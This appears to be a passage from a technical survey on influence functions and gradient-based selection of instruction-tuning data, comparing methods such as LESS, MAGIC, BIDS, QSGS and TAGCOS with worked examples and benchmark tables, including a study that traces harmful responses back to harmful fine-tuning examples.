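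The other two parts of the disagreement are smaller. Removing an example is a bigger change than a tiny reweighting, so a linear approximation adds some error. Researchers also can't invert the Hessian of a large model exactly, so they approximate the inverse.

Bae and colleagues trained several networks, removed 20 random training examples one at a time and compared the influence function's prediction with the actual change in test loss. For logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum, the two matched closely. For neural networks trained on the MNIST digits, the correlations were as follows:

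| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 removals, a correlation of 0.4 in either direction can easily arise by chance, so most of the figures for retraining are compatible with no relationship. The last column is for a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which influence functions predict well. To compute it, a researcher starts from the trained network and raises the loss on one example, while penalising changes to the network's parameters and to its predictions on the training data.

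Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF, which isn't the quantity people usually have in mind. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to find mislabelled examples, because the PBRF also works for that. It doesn't help a developer who wants to know what the model would do after retraining without some of the data.

### Noise between training runs

Even retraining doesn't give a single leave-one-out effect, because random starting parameters and batch order make two runs on the same data produce different models. Fine-tuning starts from fixed pretrained parameters, but the batch order and the starting values of any new LoRA matrices still vary.

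A single example among many thousands has a tiny effect compared with this noise. Suppose the target loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and removing one example raises the average loss by 0.0001. To make the measured difference twice its standard error, a researcher would need about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that influence scores match leave-one-out retraining poorly partly because of the test itself. An influence function can correctly predict the average effect over many training runs and still correlate weakly with the result of a single run. They propose comparing the whole distribution of outcomes with and without an example. In a small regression task, removing one training point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run, an effect that a score based on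 averages would miss.

They also give a new justification for influence functions that doesn't require the loss to have a single minimum. If stochastic gradient descent settles into any local minimum and the learning rate falls in a suitable way, the displacement $r_t$ converges to the value given by the influence function, except for a component along completely flat directions. In a regression network predicting the strength of concrete, the two had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. This supports using influence functions for models that train for a long time, but the support may not extend to short fine-tuning runs.

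### Differentiating through the training run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoid both the assumption of a minimum and the noise. They fix the random seed and the order of the data, so the final model depends only on each training example's weight. They compute the exact derivative of the target loss with respect to each example's weight, through every step of the training run.

For plain gradient descent, the result looks much like TracIn:

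$$\text{MAGIC}(z,q)=\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\;a_{t+1}\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t),\qquad a_t=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,a_{t+1}$$

Here $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$, $b$ is its size and $H_t$ is the Hessian of its average loss. TracIn would use the target's gradient at the current parameters in place of $a_{t+1}$. MAGIC starts with the target's gradient at the end of training and propagates it backwards through the steps, so $a_{t+1}$ measures how a change in the parameters at that point would affect the final target loss. The score therefore accounts for all the effects of later steps on that change, including undoing it. The general method also covers Adam.

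Ilyas and Engstrom used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on three instruction datasets. They removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same seed and compared the predicted losses on MMLU questions with the actual losses. When they removed 1% of the data, the rank correlation was 0.97. Two established methods, TRAK and the curvature-based EK-FAC, did no better than guessing.

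This result shows that it is possible to predict how removing a small share of the training data changes a fine-tuned language model, so other methods fail largely because of their approximations. But the correlation falls as the removed share grows to 20%, because the prediction is still a linear extrapolation from the full dataset. LESS removes far more than that, since it keeps only 5% of the pool.

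For each target, MAGIC also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and the result can't be reused for another target. A developer choosing data for one task could treat the average loss over all the target examples as a single target. If training lasted one epoch, this would take roughly as much computation as LESS's 4.2 passes over the pool, but the developer would have to repeat it for every new task. MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, and some standard training procedures must be modified to do so.

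### Finding harmful examples by their class

Most tests on language models don't measure the effect of removing an example. Many instead check whether the highest-scoring examples belong to the class that the researchers expect to be responsible. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used this test and found that gradient scores performed very badly.

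The models were chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, fine-tuned with LoRA on a mixture of 20 harmful examples and a varying number of harmless ones. Each harmful example paired a harmful request with an answer that complied. The table gives the percentage of the fine-tuned models' harmful responses for which the top-ranked training example was one of the 20, with examples ranked by the plain inner product or by hidden-state similarity.

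| Harmful share of the data | Llama, inner product | Llama, hidden states | Mistral, inner product | Mistral, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0 | 97.5 | 82.5 | 100 |
| 25% | 29.2 | 97.5 | 35.0 | 98.3 |
| 8% | 0.1 | 97.7 | 21.2 | 96.0 |

Picking a training example at random would be right 8% of the time in the last row. The inner product was right only 0.1% of the time on Llama, so something other than noise must have pushed harmless examples to the top. The likely cause is gradient length. The scores weren't normalised, so a few harmless examples with long gradients could have outranked the harmful ones for almost every response. LiSSA and DataInf, which approximate the inverse Hessian, reached only 0.3% and 7.3%.

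Hidden states have a smaller advantage further down the ranking. For Llama in the 8% mixture, 51% of the 20 highest-ranked examples were harmful when ranked by hidden states, and 13% when ranked by inner products. For Mistral, the figures were 16% and 11%.

An example can belong to the harmful class without causing the harmful response. Li and colleagues assumed that the harmful examples were the most influential but did not test this by removing individual examples. Hidden-state similarity is well suited to recognising texts on similar subjects, and a method could do this perfectly without any information about what the model learned from them. The 20 harmful examples may also be largely interchangeable, in which case removing any one would change little, as with the duplicates.

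The objection is weaker for the harmful examples as a group, because Li and colleagues compared models trained with and without them. Llama complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone and 90.48% after fine-tuning on the mixture, so the harmful examples caused the change. But a harmless example may still have lowered the loss on a particular harmful response more than any harmful example did, for instance by teaching the model to write numbered steps. The inner product would then correctly predict the drop in loss but wouldn't explain why the model complied.

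Li and colleagues found a similar result when they trained Llama to name which of five emotions a sentence expressed. The inner product ranked an example of the same emotion first 26.7% of the time, compared with 88.5% for hidden states. On ten types of arithmetic problem, both methods were almost always right (98% and 100%). Li and colleagues also trained new models on the examples that each method ranked highest. Hidden states gave better results on the emotion task and a grammar task, while all the methods did about equally well on arithmetic. Training new models gives better evidence than class membership, but it shows which examples are useful for training, and these may not be the ones that caused the original model's answers.

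Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor results. The most convincing is that training doesn't reach a stable minimum, which agrees with the findings of Bae and colleagues.

If the Hessian is zero in most directions, its damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity, so correcting for curvature hardly changes the score unless the gradients lie mostly in the few directions where the Hessian isn't zero. In their concrete network, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that almost none of the target gradient lay in the directions where the Hessian is zero.

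They also argue that changes in parameters don't reflect changes in behaviour, because fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved Llama's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but had very different results. However, influence functions multiply the change in parameters by the target's gradient, so two changes of the same length can get very different scores if they point in different directions.

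### Retraining without a grammatical pattern

A better test first retrains the model without a set of examples to confirm that they taught it something, then checks whether the scores can be used to find them. Sindlinger and colleagues did this in *Under the Influence* with GPT-2-style models pretrained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They chose four grammatical patterns, removed the sentences containing each pattern from the training data and trained another model on the rest.

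The first pattern was reflexive pronouns, where a model should prefer "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself". The second was words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation. The third was "there" with a quantifier, as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars". The fourth was the word order of questions such as "Which girls ran?".

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the scores only on sentence pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each pair, they subtracted a training sentence's score on the incorrect version from its score on the correct one, which removes most of what the two versions share. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the pattern.

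They compared three gradient methods. Plain gradient similarity is the cosine similarity of compressed gradients at the last checkpoint. TrackStar corrects for curvature using the average products of pairs of entries in the compressed gradients. K-FAC approximates each layer's Hessian as a combination of two much smaller matrices. All figures below are percentages for the largest model.

| Pattern | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | Top ten with the pattern, plain gradients | Top ten, TrackStar | Top ten, K-FAC |
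|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0 | 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Words needing a negation | 86.0 | 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| "There" with a quantifier | 98.1 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Question word order | 58.7 | 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

K-FAC was the best of the three on every pattern, which suggests that curvature matters for this purpose. Plain gradient similarity was the weakest on three of the patterns but did much better than TrackStar on question word order, although Sindlinger and colleagues describe it as consistently the weakest. K-FAC's advantage may not carry over to fine-tuning, since they note that plain and curvature-corrected scores often did equally well in an earlier study of misaligned behaviour.

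BM25, which only matches words, scored 100% on reflexive pronouns, better than all three. It tied with K-FAC on question word order and did worse on the other two patterns. The 100% is less impressive than it looks, because subtracting the score for "The boy hurt herself" from the score for "The boy hurt himself" leaves BM25 with little to match except "himself", and the researchers had used the same word forms to decide which sentences contained the pattern.

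The precision figures probably understate how relevant the gradient methods' choices were, because many of the high-scoring sentences without the full pattern contained part of it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "the boy". But the results depend on having a matching incorrect sentence, which a developer tracing a real output usually lacks. For reflexive pronouns and words needing a negation, K-FAC found far fewer relevant sentences when it scored only the correct version.

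The retraining also covers only whole groups. It shows that sentences with reflexive pronouns taught the model to use them, but any one of those sentences could have a leave-one-out effect close to zero. Each model came from a single training run, so some pairs may have changed from right to wrong by chance. The plain gradient score lacks the warm-up checkpoints and Adam correction used in LESS, so its weak results don't transfer directly to that method.

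### Tracing facts

Influence scores have worked less well for facts than for grammar. *Under the Influence* cites an earlier pretraining study in which TrackStar was worse than BM25 at finding sentences that state a given fact. In another study, BM25 outperformed TracIn on facts that researchers had added by fine-tuning. But LESS did better than BM25 in Jiao and colleagues' benchmark, where changed names made word matching harder.

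Sindlinger and colleagues repeated their filtering experiment with facts such as the capital of a country. They counted a training sentence as a hit if it mentioned both parts of the fact, for example both France and Paris. The best gradient method was TrackStar. At most 35% of its top ten were hits in one corpus and 26% in Wikipedia. BM25 did worse here, mainly because the subtraction left it matching little more than the name of the answer. It improved substantially when it ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

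On Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten results mentioned only one part of the fact, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% of the top ten, overlapping with these groups, were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these fragments mentioned a correct name. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute their high ranking to the normalisation of gradient lengths, which gives a single mention more weight when the text is very short. Cosine similarity thus seems to reintroduce a preference for short texts in this setting, although LESS uses it to reduce one.

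A sentence that states a fact may not be why a model gets that fact right, so BM25's success at finding such sentences doesn't prove that it finds causes. The model trained on all of Wikipedia got 659 of the tested facts right. Sindlinger and colleagues then removed every sentence they could identify that mentioned both parts of one of these facts, or only one part if that part was a less common name, and retrained the model. It still got 398 of them right. Some sentences surely escaped the filter, and some correct answers may have come from how often names occur, but the model could apparently learn many facts without training on a sentence that states them.

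## From scores for single examples to a chosen subset

The highest-scoring examples don't necessarily make the best training set, because each score estimates what an example would add on its own. If a model would learn the same thing from all the top examples, training on one leaves little to gain from the others. Some selection rules deal with this by dividing the selection budget among the target examples, and others by penalising candidates that resemble those already chosen. Both approaches seem to help most when the budget is small.

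### Why the scores don't add up

In the one-weight model from the example of exact duplicates, $w$ starts at 0 and the training and target examples share the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$. The loss starts at 0.5, and both gradients are −1. At a learning rate of 0.5, the estimated drop in target loss is 0.5 × (−1) × (−1) = 0.5.

Now suppose the pool contains two copies of this example. Each gets a score of 0.5, which adds up to a drop of 1.0, twice the whole loss. The actual training steps go as follows:

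| Step | Weight after the step | Loss after the step | Score before training | True drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Second copy | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.5 | 0.094 |

The first copy's score has the usual error from curvature. The second copy's score has a much larger error because it is computed at the starting weight, before the model has learned from the first copy. A smaller learning rate would make both scores more accurate, but the many steps of a fine-tuning run together still move the parameters a long way.

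TracIn's idealised scores add up to the total drop in loss only because they measure each training step's effect on the loss after all the earlier steps have happened. But a developer selecting data has to score every candidate before training on the chosen set.

One remedy is to include the curvature of the target loss in the estimate, as Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, do. Let $u_i$ be the change in the parameters that example $i$ causes. For a set $S$, the second-order estimate of the drop in target loss is

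$$-\nabla\ell(q;\theta)\cdot\sum_{i\in S}u_i\;-\;\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j\in S}u_i^\top H_q\,u_j$$

where $H_q$ is the Hessian of the target loss. The first part is the ordinary sum of scores. The second part contains a term for every pair of examples, which is positive when both change the parameters in ways that affect the target similarly. In the one-weight model, each copy's $u$ is 0.5. If a single step applies both changes, the estimate is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is exactly right because the weight goes to 1. Heo and colleagues take $u_i$ from an influence function, so it also includes the inverse Hessian of the training loss.

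A pair term can also be negative, which means the two examples' combined effect is greater than the sum of their scores. For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues prove that two examples with similar inputs are redundant if they have the same label and complementary if their labels differ. This makes sense because similar inputs with different labels indicate where the boundary between the classes lies.

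Their selection method starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the candidate whose predicted drop is largest after subtracting its overlap with the examples already chosen. They used it to select 5% of the pool from the LESS experiments, trained Llama-3.1-8B on the result and tested it on seven tasks. The table shows the average and the results for two of the tasks, GSM8K and AQuA, which both contain maths word problems.

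| Selection method | Average of seven tasks | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.0 | 46.8 | 24.7 |
| Influence function, scores added | 57.3 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| LESS | 61.2 | 41.8 | 8.8 |
| Influence function with pair terms | 66.9 | 52.7 | 30.9 |

The two influence-function methods differ only in the pair terms, so the 9.5-point gap between them is good evidence that redundancy lowered the score. The result for LESS is harder to interpret. Its average is below that of random selection only because of AQuA; on the other six tasks, LESS averages 69.9 and random selection 69.4. LESS scores 8.8% on AQuA, where guessing among the five options would give about 20%, so the models were probably failing to give their answers in the expected form.

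A smaller experiment shows the redundancy directly. When Heo and colleagues selected a few hundred images of handwritten digits from a pool of 5,000 by adding up the scores, a few of the ten digits dominated the set. A model can't learn to recognise digits that are missing from its training set. When they included the pair terms, the selected set was about as varied as a random one.

### Sharing the budget among the targets

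Redundancy often arises because the top examples all resemble the same few targets. Suppose there are two target examples and four candidates with these similarities:

| Candidate | Similarity to target 1 | Similarity to target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 |

**Highest similarity to any target.** LESS scores each candidate by its highest similarity to any target and keeps the top scorers. The scores are 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for D, so with a budget of two, LESS selects A and B. Neither is very similar to target 2. Ranking by average similarity would select the same two candidates.

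**Round-robin** selection, used by Ivison and colleagues, cycles through the targets until the budget runs out, giving each target the most similar candidate still in the pool. With a budget of two, target 1 gets A and target 2 gets C. With a budget of three, target 1 then also gets B. Every target gets a candidate if the budget allows, but this can be a weakness when a target doesn't represent the task. If target 2 is such an example, half of the budget of two goes to a candidate chosen for its similarity to it.

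**Nearest neighbours.** *TSDS* (Liu, Karbasi and Rekatsinas, 2024) gives each of the $M$ targets a probability of $1/M$ and splits it equally among the target's $K$ nearest candidates. A candidate's probability is the sum of the shares it receives from all the targets. In the example, A and C each get 0.5 when $K=1$, and all four candidates get 0.25 when $K=2$. The method then samples the training data at random with these probabilities.

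Near-duplicates cause a problem here. If 100 of a target's 110 nearest candidates are copies of one text, that text gets 91% of the target's share. Liu and colleagues correct for this by estimating how crowded the pool is around each candidate $x$:

$$\rho(x)=\sum_{x'\in D}\max\left(1-\frac{d(x,x')^2}{h^2},\,0\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two candidates and $h$ sets how close they must be to count as near-duplicates. A candidate with no close neighbours has a density $\rho$ of 1, and each of three identical copies has a density of 3. Each candidate then counts as $1/\rho$ examples. The 100 copies together therefore count as one example, and their text gets a share of 1/11, or 9%.

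**Optimal transport.** The nearest-neighbour rule comes from a more general problem, which is to move probability from one set of points to another at the lowest cost, where cost is the amount moved times the distance. If $\gamma_{ij}$ is the amount that goes from target $i$ to candidate $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, Liu and colleagues minimise

$$\frac{\alpha}{C}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,d_{ij}+(1-\alpha)\,G(\gamma)\qquad\text{with}\qquad\sum_j\gamma_{ij}=\frac{1}{M}\ \text{for every target } i$$

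The constant $C$ only sets the scale. $G$ measures how far the plan is from spreading every target's share evenly over the whole pool. If $\alpha$ is 1, each target's share goes to its single nearest candidate, and if $\alpha$ is 0, selection is random. When $G$ is the largest deviation from the even plan, the best solution for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is exactly the nearest-neighbour rule, and $\alpha$ determines $K$. The density correction comes from a different choice of $G$.

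Nayak and colleagues propose another version, unbalanced optimal transport, which is solved numerically. A target can send out more or less than its share, at a penalty, so an unusual target can have little effect on the solution. The rule then keeps the $B$ candidates that receive the most. In their controlled comparison of selection rules, LESS's rule was often the weakest.

Liu and colleagues tested the density-corrected rule with LESS's gradients on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Averaged over both models and three benchmarks, it outperformed LESS by about 2.1 points at a budget of 0.5%, 1.6 points at 1% and 0.7 points at 5%. Part of this gain may come from variety rather than better coverage of the targets, because the method draws a new sample for each epoch. A second test isolates the density correction better. When they duplicated 1% of the pool up to 1,000 times, their method's results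 stayed stable, while the baselines' results fell by two points.

### When a developer wants several abilities at once

Xia and colleagues designed LESS to improve one target task at a time. A developer who wants a model to be good at coding, maths and following instructions has to compare scores across tasks, and the scores may be on different scales. Dai, Zhang and colleagues studied this problem in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025). They used 350 target examples, 50 from each of seven benchmarks, and a pool of 288,000 reasoning examples. Two of the benchmarks tested coding, two tested maths, and the others were BBH, MMLU and IFEval.

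The scores for MMLU were much higher on average than those for BBH, even though the pool consists of reasoning problems, which are less related to MMLU. LESS averages the scores within each task and ranks candidates by their highest task average, so it mostly selected examples for MMLU. This didn't improve accuracy on MMLU, which was slightly lower than with random selection at budgets of 10% and 15%. Dai and colleagues found that tasks with short answers tend to have higher scores, which may explain part of the imbalance. But the pattern didn't hold for IFEval or among the examples within a task.

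Their method, BIDS, first puts all the targets on the same scale. If $A_{ij}$ is the score of candidate $i$ for target $j$, it subtracts the average of all candidates' scores for that target, $\mu_j$, and divides by their standard deviation, $\sigma_j$:

$$\tilde{A}_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

It then builds the subset $T$ one example at a time, always adding the candidate with the highest value of

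$$\max_j\left(\tilde{A}_{ij}-\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{k\in T}\tilde{A}_{kj}\right)$$

This is the largest amount by which the candidate's score exceeds the current subset's average on any target. The average is low for targets that the subset helps little, so candidates that help with those targets are likely to rank highest.

In the example with four candidates, the normalised scores are (1.00, −0.85) for A, (0.71, −0.85) for B, (−1.00, 1.09) for C and (−0.71, 0.61) for D. BIDS picks C first, because 0.5 is higher relative to the other scores for target 2 than 0.9 is relative to those for target 1. The subset's average on target 1 is then −1.00. BIDS picks A next, because A exceeds that average by 2.00, compared with 1.71 for B and 0.29 for D. Round-robin selects the same pair.

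Dai and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the selected data and averaged the results over the seven benchmarks:

| Budget | Random | LESS | BIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43.4 | 43.9 | 44.6 |
| 10% | 44.9 | 44.4 | 46.0 |
| 15% | 45.7 | 45.2 | 46.1 |

At the 10% budget, ranking examples by their highest raw score for any single target gave an average of 45.0. Normalisation alone raised this to 45.6, and choosing examples one at a time raised it to 46.0. Each change lowered the selected examples' average scores on the best-served targets, yet the models improved. This is further evidence that a high total score doesn't make a good training set.

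Much of the improvement comes from one benchmark, IFEval. With 10% of the data, it accounts for about two-thirds of the advantage over random selection; BIDS scored 23.4 on it and random selection scored 17.8. Four epochs on 15% of the data averaged 47.1, slightly above the 46.9 from one epoch on the whole pool, but without IFEval the whole pool is ahead by 51.8 to 51.0.

BIDS had a much larger advantage on the pool from the LESS experiments. At a 10% budget, it averaged 44.4 across five benchmarks, compared with 37.8 for LESS and 38.4 for random selection. Most of the gap to LESS comes from BBH (53.5 against 24.3), where models trained on LESS's selection tended to write "Let's think step by step" and then stop. This serious failure has more to do with the form of the answers than with reasoning ability.

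BIDS also works with other kinds of scores. At a 5% budget, it raised the average for hidden-state similarity from 41.8 to 44.8, slightly above the 44.6 for gradients. How the subset is assembled can therefore matter more than the choice between gradients and hidden states. Once the scores exist, BIDS runs in less than a minute.

### Penalising similar examples

Round-robin and BIDS can still choose near-copies, because neither compares the candidates with each other. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* does this with a method called QSGS. It looks for the subset $S$ with the highest value of

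$$f(S)=\sum_{z\in S}\text{Rel}(z)-\lambda\sum_{\substack{z,z'\in S\\ z\neq z'}}w(z,z')$$

$\text{Rel}(z)$ is the sum of the candidate's influence scores over all the targets, $w(z,z')$ is the similarity of two candidates' gradients, and $\lambda$ sets how much redundancy counts. The second sum is a version of the graph-cut function and has the same form as Heo and colleagues' pair terms, except that the developer chooses $\lambda$ instead of deriving the penalty from the curvature of the loss.

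The function $f$ is submodular, which means that adding an example to a set never helps more than adding it to a smaller part of that set. QSGS adds examples one at a time, each time choosing the one with the largest gain:

$$\text{Rel}(z)-2\lambda\sum_{z'\in S}w(z,z')$$

In the example, the relevance is 1.0 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.7 for both C and D, so A comes first. Suppose A's gradient has a similarity of 0.9 with B's, 0.1 with C's and 0.2 with D's. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the gains are 0 for B, 0.6 for C and 0.5 for D, so C comes next. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, B has the largest gain at 0.72, and the result is the same as LESS's. This greedy procedure isn't guaranteed to come close to the best subset, because adding a redundant example can lower $f$.

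The main tests use a budget of 0.5%, or about 1,350 examples from the pool in the LESS experiments. QSGS did better than LESS for all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, by 1.6 points on average. For Llama-2-7B on MMLU, the gap grew as the budget shrank:

| Budget | Random | LESS | QSGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| 1% | 45.9 | 46.3 | 48.5 |
| 0.5% | 45.0 | 45.2 | 47.9 |

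Only part of the 2.7-point gap at 0.5% comes from the penalty. Taking the top scorers by QSGS's own scores, which give more weight to early checkpoints, reached 45.9. The graph cut raised this to 47.4. The last 0.5 points came from adding up to ten synthetic examples, which the warm-up model writes and QSGS selects to cover gradient directions missing from the subset.

These improvements are also small compared with what simpler methods achieve. BM25 scored 46.6 on MMLU and 39.8 on BBH, better than LESS on both and 0.3 points behind QSGS on BBH. The results don't include the untuned model, but Liu and colleagues measured 45.7 on MMLU for Llama-2-7B without fine-tuning. If the two evaluations are comparable, LESS's 1,350 examples didn't improve the model's MMLU score.

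Another submodular function, facility location, did worse than taking the top scorers. It counts only each target's similarity to the closest selected example. In the four-candidate example, once A and C are selected, neither B nor D is closer to any target than A or C, so both have zero gain and the choice between them is arbitrary. On MMLU, gains fell to zero after only about ten examples, so the rest of the selection was effectively random.

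The penalty also depends on how QSGS measures similarity. It worked well with gradients compressed to 1,024 numbers, but accuracy fell to 45.1 with full gradients. The QSGS paper suggests that full gradients are nearly at right angles to one another, which makes the penalty vanish, and that compression restores the similarities. However, compressing by random projection leaves inner products unchanged on average, so it shouldn't make similar examples look more alike, and the cause is unclear.

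### Selecting without a target

A developer who wants a general-purpose model may have no target examples. For this case, *TAGCOS* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients to find a small subset that trains the model in roughly the same way as the whole pool. If the subset's average gradient stays close to the pool's throughout training, a model trained on the subset should end up similar to one trained on the pool.

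TAGCOS computes compressed Adam updates after a warm-up, as LESS does, and groups the pool into 100 clusters of examples with similar gradients. Each cluster gets a share of the budget proportional to its size. Within each cluster, TAGCOS uses orthogonal matching pursuit to select examples whose weighted gradients add up to the cluster's average.

Suppose a cluster contains three gradients, (1, 0), (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.9), with an average of (0.6, 0.3). The procedure first picks (1, 0), which has the largest inner product with the average, and gives it a weight of 0.6. This leaves a remainder of (0, 0.3). The gradient (0.8, 0) has zero inner product with the remainder, so the procedure picks (0, 0.9) next and gives it a weight of one-third. The weighted sum of the two chosen gradients then equals the average. The procedure avoids redundancy because it compares each new candidate with the remainder.

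Zhang and colleagues selected 5% of a pool of 1.07 million examples from 17 instruction datasets and trained Llama-2-7B on that subset. The model averaged 48.4 on TyDiQA, MMLU and BBH, compared with 46.8 for random selection and 49.6 for the whole pool. Matching pursuit without clusters also scored 46.8, so the clusters seem essential.

The result is sensitive to the settings, though. The average was 46.5 with 20 clusters and 47.4 with 200. Using checkpoints from the whole warm-up instead of its early part reduced the average to 46.6, no better than random selection. Most of the improvement over random selection came from BBH, where TAGCOS scored 44.3 and random selection 41.4.

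## Whether models trained on the selected data do better

Selecting fine-tuning data by gradient similarity often gives better accuracy than random selection, but usually by only a few points, and some later comparisons found no gain. The gain tends to be larger when the budget is small and the model doesn't already do well on the task. Gradient similarity predicts the loss on the target examples much more reliably than it predicts accuracy on new questions. Selecting by hidden-state similarity takes less computation and often gives equal or better accuracy.

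### The original LESS results

Xia and colleagues tested LESS on a pool of about 270,000 examples from four collections. FLAN V2 and CoT are existing language datasets converted into instructions, while Dolly and Open Assistant contain human-written answers. The pool had no obvious examples of the three target tasks. They used 285 target examples for MMLU, nine for TyDiQA and 69 for BBH (three for each of its 23 tasks). For each target task, they selected 5% of the pool, fine-tuned three different models on that data and averaged the results over three random seeds.

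| Model | Task | Whole pool | Random 5% | LESS 5% | LESS minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 51.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | 3.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | TyDiQA | 54.0 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | BBH | 43.2 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 2.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 54.5 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | TyDiQA | 54.3 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | BBH | 50.8 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 3.6 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 60.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 1.8 |
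| Mistral-7B | TyDiQA | 57.7 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 3.4 |
| Mistral-7B | BBH | 53.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 1.5 |

LESS did better than random selection in all nine cases, by 0.6 to 3.7 points and 2.5 on average. Xia and colleagues describe the gain as 2 to 5 points, but it is below 2 in four of the nine. LESS also did better than training on the whole pool in five cases, including all three tasks for Mistral-7B. On BBH, however, Mistral-7B did better even with a random 5% than with the whole pool, so half of LESS's three-point lead there comes from training on less data rather than from choosing the right examples.

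The smallest gains are within the noise. For Llama-2-13B on MMLU, the gain of 0.6 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.7 across seeds. The BBH test has only 920 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of questions alone. Part of this error cancels when comparing two models on the same questions.

Xia and colleagues also compared LESS on Llama-2-7B with methods that need less computation. Averaged over the three tasks, LESS scored 49.3, BM25 46.7, random selection 46.0, hidden-state similarity 42.8, and DSIR, which matches short word sequences, 42.5. These results seemed to show that gradients were necessary, since BM25 was barely better than random selection and the other two methods were clearly worse. In later studies, LESS kept some of its advantage over random selection but did worse than hidden-state similarity.

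### Separating the score from the selection rule

Each new paper changed several parts of the method at once, so it is hard to tell which part makes the difference. Ivison and colleagues, for instance, used a different pool, budget, selection rule and similarity measure from Xia and colleagues. Nayak and colleagues therefore varied one part at a time. They compared three ways of representing an example, combining them with five selection rules and always measuring closeness by cosine similarity. The three representations were LESS gradients, the hidden states of RDS+ and the output of GTR-T5, an off-the-shelf text-embedding model.

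The main pool had about 198,000 examples from the datasets considered for Tülu 2, an openly documented instruction-tuned model. The target tasks were BBH (81 target examples), TyDiQA (9), GSM8K (8), a set of programming problems called Codex (16) and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (70). The original MMLU was left out because scores on it barely change with the training data.

The first experiment tested whether examples closer to the targets are better to train on. For each representation, Nayak and colleagues ordered the pool by round-robin selection, split the ordering into ten equal groups and took the first 500 examples from each group. They trained Llama-2-7B separately on each set of 500, then measured its loss on the target examples and its performance on the test questions.

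With LESS gradients, the loss rose steadily from the closest group to the farthest, and the closest group gave the lowest loss on all five tasks. With hidden states and embeddings, distance and loss were only weakly or inconsistently related. The farthest group had the lowest loss in two cases, BBH with hidden states and MMLU-Pro with embeddings. The result for gradients also held on four newer models and on a second pool.

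This is good evidence that the gradient score works as derived, even after many training steps. But the experiment measures loss on the same examples used to select the data (only eight for GSM8K), not on new questions.

On four of the five tasks, models did worse on the test questions as gradient distance increased. This relationship was again more consistent than with the other two representations. But on four of the five tasks, models trained on the closest examples by embedding did better than those trained on the closest by gradient. Gradient distance can therefore rank subsets chosen by gradients even when the best of them is no better than a subset chosen some other way.

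The ranking also stops being useful among the closest examples. When Nayak and colleagues split the closest tenth of the pool into ten smaller groups, gradient distance still predicted the loss, but test performance differed little between the groups. Many subsets of that tenth seem about equally good.

Next, they varied the budget from 500 to 10,000 selected examples, always using round-robin selection and training three models for each setting. LESS gradients gave the lowest target loss on every task and the best test performance on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro. Hidden states gave the best test performance on GSM8K at every budget. Random selection was weakest relative to the other methods at small budgets. At larger budgets, it often matched some of them and was competitive on Codex, while hidden states and embeddings sometimes gave a higher target loss than random selection.

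Among selection rules applied to the same LESS gradients, round-robin did best at small budgets, while unbalanced optimal transport and the density-corrected nearest-neighbour rule did better at larger ones. LESS's own rule did worse than the others on three of the five tasks, probably because it selects examples close to only some of the targets. Some published comparisons with LESS may therefore understate how well its gradients work with a better rule.

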